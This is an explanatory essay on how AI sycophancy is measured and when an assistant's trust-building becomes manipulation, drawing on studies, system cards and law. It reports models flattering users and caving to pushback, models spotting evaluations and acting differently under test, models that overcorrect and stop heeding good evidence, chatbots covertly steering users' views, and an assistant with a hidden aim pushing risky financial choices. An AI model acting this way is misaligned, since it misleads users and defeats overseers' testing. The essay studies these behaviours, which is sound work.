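### What a sycophancy test counts

Developers need to know whether such repairs work, but tests of sycophancy measure different things. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use the word for agreeing with false claims, praising people too much and withholding criticism. ELEPHANT, a test by Cheng, Yu and colleagues, instead covers replies that protect a user's self-image. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that no study had asked people whether the replies seemed sycophantic.

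Many tests report a flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer after a user pushes back. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 questions right and then change 20 answers under pressure, so both have a flip rate of 20%. One corrects 18 mistakes and abandons 2 right answers, so it ends with 96 right. The other corrects 2 mistakes and abandons 18 right answers, so it ends with 64 right.

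Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that how often a model changes its answer also depends on how the user pushes back. They ran about 760,000 trials on 11 models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main set, a model judged whether an action in a short story was wrong, received one line from the user and answered again. Models sometimes change their answers without any pressure, so the researchers repeated each trial without the user's line and subtracted the rate of changed answers in those repeats. The table shows the remaining increase, in percentage points, for four of the models.

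| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User mildly questions the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. A company could therefore make its model look better or worse than a rival's just by choosing how the pressure is worded.

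Averages also obscure how easily a model gives way on hard cases. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Sonnet 5 changed its answer 25.5 points more often overall, but 91.7 points more often on the ten stories where its own judgement was most divided. Someone with a difficult moral question is likely to be asking about such a case. The stories have no agreed right answers, so these shifts measure how easily a model is swayed, not how often it is wrong. On arithmetic problems, which do have right answers, Huang and Zhang found that one model reworked the problem and corrected itself under pressure, while another dropped correct answers without showing any new working.

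### Measuring partial agreement

A model can also defer to a user without changing its answer. For example, it may think the hospital probably charged correctly but tell a user who is convinced the bill is wrong that "there may be something in this". A flip rate does not count this kind of deference.

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured such shifts by degree. They wrote 349 factual claims and had language models compose about 11,000 messages, some from people who believed a claim and some from people who doubted it. They filtered out messages that contained new evidence. Other models then estimated how probable each user and each reply made the claim sound. The researchers fitted a line for each claim:

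**log-odds in the reply = constant + slope × log-odds in the user's message**

Log-odds are the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). The Pander Score is the average slope times 100, so a model scores 0 if its replies don't change with the user's beliefs and 100 if they change as much as those beliefs do.

The researchers tested 18 models, first with users who were discussing a claim and then with users who assigned a task that took the claim for granted. The table gives the scores for six developers' flagship models as of August 2026.

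| Model | Conversation | Instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

Suppose a model's reply makes a claim sound 50% likely when the user is undecided. If the user is 90% sure of the claim, GLM-5.2's slope implies that its reply would make the claim sound 65% likely in conversation and 82% likely in a task. Fable 5's slope implies about 51% and 60%.

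All 18 models deferred more when they were given a task. Going along with an instruction is often right, as when a student wants talking points for one side of a debate, so the researchers kept only tasks in which the truth clearly mattered. In one, a doctor says a patient's symptoms show no serious risk and asks for a report supporting discharge. A model can correct a false claim without refusing the task. When asked to write a sign containing an exaggerated health statistic, Fable 5 wrote the sign and corrected the number, while Grok 4.6 repeated it.

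This could happen to the woman if she asked for a letter complaining about the double charge. An assistant that would have questioned in conversation whether she was charged twice might state it as fact in the letter, and she would send the mistake to the hospital under her own name.

The rankings are more dependable than the scores. The rankings barely changed when Botas and colleagues used different models as judges, but every model's score for instructions was 6 to 34 points higher with one judge alone than with the other. All the messages were in English. Each conversation lasted one turn, so the scores don't show whether a model would give way after repeated pressure.

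### What developers report

Developers report how they tested a new model in documents called system cards. In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" since Sonnet 4.6. Huang and Zhang's results support this for cases where the user questions an answer. Changed answers then rose by 4.0 points for Sonnet 5 and 15.2 for Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 5 did far worse when the user stated an opposing opinion, with a rise of 25.5 points against 2.9. Anthropic may have tested something else, but a reported improvement is of little use to a buyer unless it specifies the kind of pressure tested.

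Anthropic has also examined real conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, using an automatic classifier to check for signs such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. According to a passage Willison quoted in May 2026, the classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Users can rarely catch the model in an error on either subject. Studying real use is valuable because it avoids artificial prompts, but here the company was judging its own product with its own classifier.

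Results from artificial tests have become harder to interpret because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audits, up from 32% for Opus 5, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If a model were more candid when it detected a test, it would appear less sycophantic in testing than it is with users.

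### When a model stops listening

Developers can also overcorrect for flattery. Anthropic qualified its praise of Sonnet 5 with a remark about "wet blanket" responses. A model that discourages every idea is no more informative than one that praises them all. More seriously, a model trained to resist users may also resist good arguments.

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* compares how often models adopted an answer when a user suggested it and when a reliable source did, such as an expert or a textbook. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so a good model should often have changed its answer.

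| Model | Adopted the user's suggestion | Adopted a reliable source's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic, but it also didn't follow most of the good advice. Sonnet 5 followed both bare opinions and credible sources too readily, but it distinguished between them more than Opus 5 did, with a gap between the columns of 20 points compared with 6. Opus 5 was just as hard to sway in Huang and Zhang's moral stories, even when its own judgement was divided.

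Simple fixes had the same side effect. A system prompt against sycophancy that mentioned only the user made models less sycophantic but also less willing to follow reliable sources. The two declines were closely correlated (0.87) among the commercial models. In open models, the researchers found a tiny group of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that supported sycophancy and set them to zero. This reduced sycophancy but also weakened the models' response to corrections from reliable sources.

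These results seem to contradict those of Vennemeyer and colleagues, who suppressed false agreement without affecting true agreement. But their models already had the right answer, so agreeing with a true claim didn't require them to change it. A fix could pass that test and still leave a model unable to learn from a user who has information it lacks.

The researchers also told models that only a private grader would see the answer, and the models followed users' mistaken beliefs about as often as when the user would see it. This counts against the idea that a model agrees only to please the user. Preference training could still have caused the habit, since a model can keep a trained habit even when the user won't see the answer.

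A test for the billing assistant should therefore include messages that should change its estimate. Suppose the assistant estimates a 50% chance that the hospital charged twice for one blood test. In one message, the woman says only that she is certain it did. In another, she says that the nurse drew blood just once. Assume she is four times as likely to say this if the second charge is a mistake than if the charge is correct. By Bayes' rule, the second message should raise the assistant's estimate to 80%.

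| Assistant | No opinion | "I'm certain they charged me twice" | "The nurse drew blood only once" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive to evidence | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Sycophantic | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Stubborn | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The responsive and stubborn assistants would get the same Pander Score, because the score leaves out messages that contain new evidence. The woman would notice the difference as soon as she mentioned the nurse.

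## When does winning trust become manipulation?

An assistant could respond to the woman's evidence as it should and still manipulate her into trusting it. The staged arithmetic slip is clearly manipulative because the assistant lies about it. Designers can also reassure sceptics in milder ways, such as having the assistant adopt a user's turns of phrase or avoid arguments, and it is harder to say which of these are manipulative.

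### Three accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have proposed several definitions of manipulation, but none handles every ordinary case well, according to *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026).

One account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be a clear example if it worked as well as people imagine. But making a friend feel guilty doesn't bypass the friend's reasoning, so on a strict reading a guilt trip isn't manipulation. A looser reading counts any non-rational influence as manipulation, including dressing smartly for a job interview, since one good suit is poor evidence of what someone is usually like.

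The staged slip is also an awkward case for the account that defines manipulation as bypassing someone's judgement. The trick works because the woman reasons, sensibly, that an assistant that admits mistakes is more honest than one that hides them. The account therefore covers this case only if giving someone false information counts as bypassing their judgement.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits both the staged slip and an undisclosed referral fee, but it excludes open pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would call nagging manipulative. Defenders can reply that a parent who sees what is going on and gives in anyway has made her own decision, for a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it abandons part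 of what people ordinarily mean by "manipulation". The definition also includes some influence that seems helpful, such as when a man wants to drink less and his friends, without telling him, post accurate articles about alcohol where he will see them.

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to give someone false beliefs, draw their attention away from what matters for the choice, or stir emotions that don't suit the situation. For example, a manipulator might frighten the woman about debt collectors so that she takes the lender's payment plan. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this as the most influential account but rejects it, because charm, nagging and emotional blackmail can work without giving anyone a false belief or an unsuitable feeling. Noggle has since widened his account to include the mistake of giving in against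 one's better judgement, though it is unclear whether pressure always works that way.

Noggle's original version also depends on what the manipulator thinks is faulty. This makes it hard to apply to chatbots, which may have no such opinions, and to companies that never decided to manipulate anyone. Williams and colleagues found that a model can learn to manipulate susceptible users just from training on approval. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, fits these cases better. Klenk thinks manipulators are negligent because they choose a method of influence without caring whether it reveals any reason to do what the manipulator wants. On this view, a company manipulates its users if it picks a tone because the tone raises trust scores and never asks whether the tone tells people anything about the product.

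### Two tests for four tactics

A designer can ask two questions about a tactic to spot most problems without choosing between these accounts. The first, the disclosure test, is whether the tactic would still work if the assistant explained what it was doing and why. The second, the unreliable-system test, is whether the tactic would work equally well for an assistant that gave bad advice.

Bayes' rule shows why the unreliable-system test matters. Suppose the woman thinks there is a 40% chance that the assistant is reliable. A reliable assistant would use some tactic with probability *a* and an unreliable one with probability *b*. Once she has seen the tactic, her estimate should be

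**0.4*a* / (0.4*a* + 0.6*b*)**

Suppose a sceptical user thinks there is a 40% chance that an assistant is reliable. If reliable and unreliable assistants are equally likely to say something soothing, hearing it should leave her estimate at 40%, and any trust she gains comes from something other than evidence. If the assistant instead points to two matching lines on her bill, which a reliable assistant would manage 80% of the time and an unreliable one 20%, her estimate should rise to 73%.

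The table applies both tests to four tactics that a designer might use on a sceptic. The answers are judgements, not experimental results.

| Tactic | Would it work if disclosed? | Would it work equally well for an unreliable system? |
|---|---|---|
| Asking what worries the user and answering it | Yes | Not if she can check the answer |
| Copying the user's way of speaking | Partly | Yes |
| Professing to share the user's doubts about AI | Hardly | Yes |
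| Concealing disagreement | No | Yes |

An assistant can openly tell a user that it is asking about her worries so that it can address them. If she fears that the company will sell her medical details, a link to the clause on when the company deletes uploaded bills is better than a statement that it values her privacy. Any company can make that statement, but she can read the clause and hold the company to it. Asking about her worries would become manipulative if the assistant used her reply to work out which reassurance she was least likely to question.

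One reason to copy a user's style is to be clearer. Someone who writes in short, plain sentences may find short, plain replies easier to follow, and the assistant could tell her so. Calling a user "mate", as one chatbot in the diary study did, doesn't make a reply clearer. The word might keep some of its effect even if the chatbot disclosed why it used it, because people can enjoy familiarity even when they know its source. But an unreliable assistant can copy a user's style just as well as a reliable one, so the style is no reason to follow its advice.

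It is worse for the assistant to say "I'm wary of AI too." It is doubtful that a chatbot can be wary of anything, and the remark would be much less appealing if the assistant added that sceptics tend to respond well to it. The remark may not even work, since Kadambi and colleagues' chatbot gained no extra trust by claiming to share users' feelings. A designer could instead have the assistant say that it sometimes misreads billing codes and ask the user to compare the two lines herself, which gives her a specific reason for doubt and a way to check it.

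Hiding disagreement from a user stops working once the assistant tells her about it, because telling her reveals the disagreement. It can also be hard to detect, because agreement without praise can seem authentic. But silence isn't always concealment. If she complains about the governor while asking about her bill, the assistant doesn't need to give its opinion of the governor. It does need to tell her that the emergency fee matches her insurance policy, because she is about to dispute the fee.

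Neither test fully defines manipulation. Nagging passes the disclosure test because it works even when people know it is happening. Some harmless practices fail the test, such as a training exercise in which an assistant makes deliberate errors for users to find. The exercise wouldn't work if users knew where the errors were, but they can agree to it beforehand.

### Is all rapport manipulation?

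A critic might say that all rapport is influence, so these tests condemn ordinary kindness. Doctors, teachers and shopkeepers adjust their manner to put people at ease, and few of them could announce it without some awkwardness. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen accepts that much rapport is manipulation but denies that manipulation is typically bad. He counts the small non-rational influences that calm people's insecurities as manipulation, and thinks human cooperation depends on them. An assistant also has to have some manner, and a curt one would influence people too.

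The fact that no manner is neutral doesn't excuse every deliberate choice of manner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, an assistant can't avoid having a tone, but that doesn't entitle a company to try out a hundred tones and keep the one that sells the most payment plans, which is more than a friendly shopkeeper does.

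The purpose of the rapport also matters. A kind manner can help the woman describe her night in the emergency department, so that the assistant learns more about which tests she had. It can also make her stop checking the assistant's claims, in which case she is treating kindness as evidence of accuracy. Designers can't separate these effects completely, because warmth alone can make a chatbot seem more competent. But they can make sure the assistant explains the basis for its claims whenever the user has something to lose, so that she can judge them by more than its manner.

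### Tricking people for their own good

Suppose the assistant is excellent, and the woman's distrust is costing her money. A company might think that tricking her into trusting the assistant would help her.

Scientific American's *People Don't Learn to Trust Bots* describes an experiment from before the current generation of chatbots that tested something similar. Pairs of players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Both did best in the long run by cooperating, but either could gain points in the short term through betrayal. Sometimes one player was an algorithm, which played 50 rounds against each human opponent. It won more cooperation than real people did when it posed as a person, but it won less when it played openly as a bot, although its strategy was clearly better for both sides. The researchers then told players that, according to the data, people did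 better if they treated the bot as human, but this had no effect.

Posing as human fails the disclosure test, even though the problem here was the players' prejudice and not the bot's strategy. It also fails the unreliable-system test, because a bot programmed to betray its partner in the last round could pass as human just as easily. The researchers suggested asking the public for general permission to hide a bot's identity sometimes, but that permission would also cover the bot that betrays its partner.

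People may have become less prejudiced against AI since then. In the study of conspiracy beliefs that Dolan reported, an AI's arguments worked whether or not people knew they came from an AI. Designers therefore have less of an excuse for hiding that an argument comes from an AI.

Most philosophers don't think that manipulation is always wrong, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. If a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision, he has probably done the right thing, but it would have been better to find another way. By that reasoning, tricking a sceptic into trusting a good assistant is hard to justify, because the company that makes it can usually show her evidence instead. The company also has a financial interest in believing that its assistant deserves her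 trust, so it is badly placed to judge whether trusting it would benefit her.

### What developers and the law forbid

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It forbids flattery, hidden agendas, techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses, and even white lies, which would rule out falsely claiming to share a user's doubts. One of its rules of thumb, which closely resembles the disclosure test, is that something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone.

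In the 2025 versions of its equivalent, the Model Spec, OpenAI told its models not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda through psychological manipulation, selective emphasis or leaving out relevant facts. It also told them not to flatter users or always agree with them, and to keep the facts in an answer the same however the user words the question.

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules on flattery. On manipulation, Anthropic focuses more on which kinds of influence are legitimate, while OpenAI focuses more on how a model might slant an answer. Both let businesses that build on their models keep system prompts confidential, within limits. For example, Anthropic doesn't allow a business to turn Claude against its users' basic interests. But a user who can't see the system prompt has to trust that the business is following the rules.

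Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has more force. It has applied since February 2025, and companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It also covers much less. It prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if all of these conditions hold:

- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This can be either its aim or its effect.
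- It leads someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to that person or others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate clause prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

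The staged slip is deceptive. If it led the woman to take a loan that she would otherwise have refused, it might well meet the first two conditions. But if the loan cost her an extra $60 in interest, a regulator would struggle to call the harm significant. A loan that she couldn't repay would be a stronger case. If a company only made her trust its assistant more, and she made no harmful decision as a result, it would probably not break Article 5, although laws on unfair commercial practices might still apply. Posing as human falls under Article 50, which requires providers to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious.

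### Covert persuasion is weaker than it sounds

Hidden persuasion was much weaker than open persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), even though people can't guard against influence they don't notice.

Researchers built their own chatbot service and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 American voters to one of three groups. For eight weeks, the chatbot in the covert group argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever it could raise the subject naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

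Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for one open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert persuasion would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings for the message, but 40% of the covert group still had no conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. Even among people who received the message, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 standard deviations, possibly because the message was so brief. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

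People in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the other participants did. A company or regulator that monitored only trust ratings would have missed the manipulation.

This is little comfort to the woman with the hospital bill. She has already brought up money, so an assistant promoting a lender doesn't have to wait for a chance to mention it. In an earlier part of the study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that was secretly instructed to be either positive or balanced about it. The positive version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. Covert influence therefore seems considerably stronger when the user is already discussing the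 subject.

The study's covert chatbot ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, which the researchers chose partly for their ability to take advantage of openings in a conversation. It is hard to reconcile a Claude model following such instructions with Anthropic's ban on hidden agendas.

### Facts can fail the test too

Open persuasion at least gives people a chance to resist, but AI systems have become very good at it. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people with proven skill at persuasion could still do better than AI. In most of their experiments, British participants rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again.

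| Human persuaders | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the issues, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence.

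The AI's main advantage seems to have been volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The shift in opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again five to ten months later.

People could hardly tell when the AI or human persuader had misled them. Their sense that they had been told lies or made-up things barely correlated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

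A conversation full of facts can therefore fail the unreliable-system test if the user has no way to check them. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, an earlier study of 76,977 people by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, found that the training methods and prompts that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. To earn the woman's trust, an assistant would do better to show her one duplicate code that she can find on her bill than thirty statistics about hospital charges.

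In the same study, models were persuasive by 8.5 points without personal information about participants. Giving them such information, including participants' reasons for their views, added only 0.43 points on average. This is some reassurance about assistants that ask what worries a user, because a company may not gain much by using a sceptic's worries against her, at least in politics.

### Exposing the tactics

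Another defence is to point out manipulation as it happens. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, had 488 Americans ask an assistant for advice on everyday subjects such as managing money. The assistant had a hidden, harmful aim, such as nudging people towards risky financial decisions, and could draw on 17 manipulative tactics, including flattery and false scarcity.

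Of the 488 people, 250 saw an ordinary conversation. The other 238 used an interface called DISARM, which interrupted after the assistant's third reply to warn that the assistant could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Users could click to see the exact words, how they might work and their hidden aim.

With DISARM, people's beliefs moved 3.3 points out of 100 in the direction the assistant was pushing, compared with 15.3 points without it. Exposure also greatly reduced trust in the assistant.

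| Rating of the assistant | Tactics hidden | Tactics exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Had good intentions | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Reliable | 4.78 | 3.23 |
| Capable | 5.09 | 4.09 |
| Sincere | 4.51 | 2.89 |
| Ethical | 4.59 | 2.81 |
| I plan to act on some of its advice | 4.24 | 3.23 |

The middle column is perhaps the more alarming. An assistant working against its users scored above the midpoint on every quality. Most of that trust was unearned by the disclosure test, because it fell sharply once people could see how the assistant had won it. They still thought the assistant fairly capable, which is reasonable, since manipulating people takes some skill.

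Trust in AI assistants in general also fell, but by much less. Agreement that assistants are honest about what they are trying to do dropped from 5.03 to 4.52 in the group without DISARM and from 4.83 to 4.26 in the group with it. Agreement that assistants have users' best interests in mind fell from 4.61 to 4.18 with DISARM and hardly changed without it. Smith and colleagues took these final ratings after telling both groups about the manipulation, so the figures don't show what DISARM alone does to trust in AI. But they suggest that one dishonest assistant can make people trust honest ones less.

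A company couldn't simply add DISARM to someone else's chatbot. DISARM's labels were accurate because the manipulative assistant recorded which tactic it planned to use before writing each reply. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels barely matched theirs, scoring 0.01 to 0.11.

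Even with accurate labels, people seldom confronted the assistant. About 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged its motives. They were much more likely to argue with its claims or ask for something more specific.

#### Short warnings

Users can be given a general warning about manipulation without a tool to detect it. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) ran two experiments in which 3,208 Americans discussed political issues with a model that was trying to change their minds. Some participants first read a few sentences explaining that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present information selectively.

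The warning cut the change in people's opinions by about 48%. That was only about 2 points out of 100, because the models didn't move people far to begin with. Telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference. Trust in generative AI fell by less than 1 point out of 100, which could easily be chance.

This seems to conflict with Costello and colleagues' finding that telling people an AI would try to change their minds about a conspiracy theory made little difference. But Costello and colleagues disclosed only the AI's aim, whereas Orchinik and Rand also gave people a reason to doubt the evidence. Political questions often have good arguments on both sides, so a reader who suspects a one-sided selection is usually right. That suspicion is less justified when the AI argues against a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that the Moon landings were fake,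 because there are fewer good arguments for it to leave out.

The difference also shows a limit of the disclosure test. A warning that a model may be biased could weaken an honest argument as well as a manipulative one, so a loss of influence after a warning doesn't prove that the influence was manipulative. No experiment has tested DISARM or the short warning for this problem, because every participant discussed the main subject with an AI that was trying to sway them. If a warning makes people discount an honest assistant as much as a manipulative one, it has made them more suspicious but no better at telling which is which.

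A sceptic like the woman with the bill may gain little from a general warning, since she already believes it. A notice beside the payment plan saying that the lender pays for referrals would be more useful. She would then know which piece of advice to doubt, and the notice would give her no reason to doubt the assistant's reading of the billing codes.
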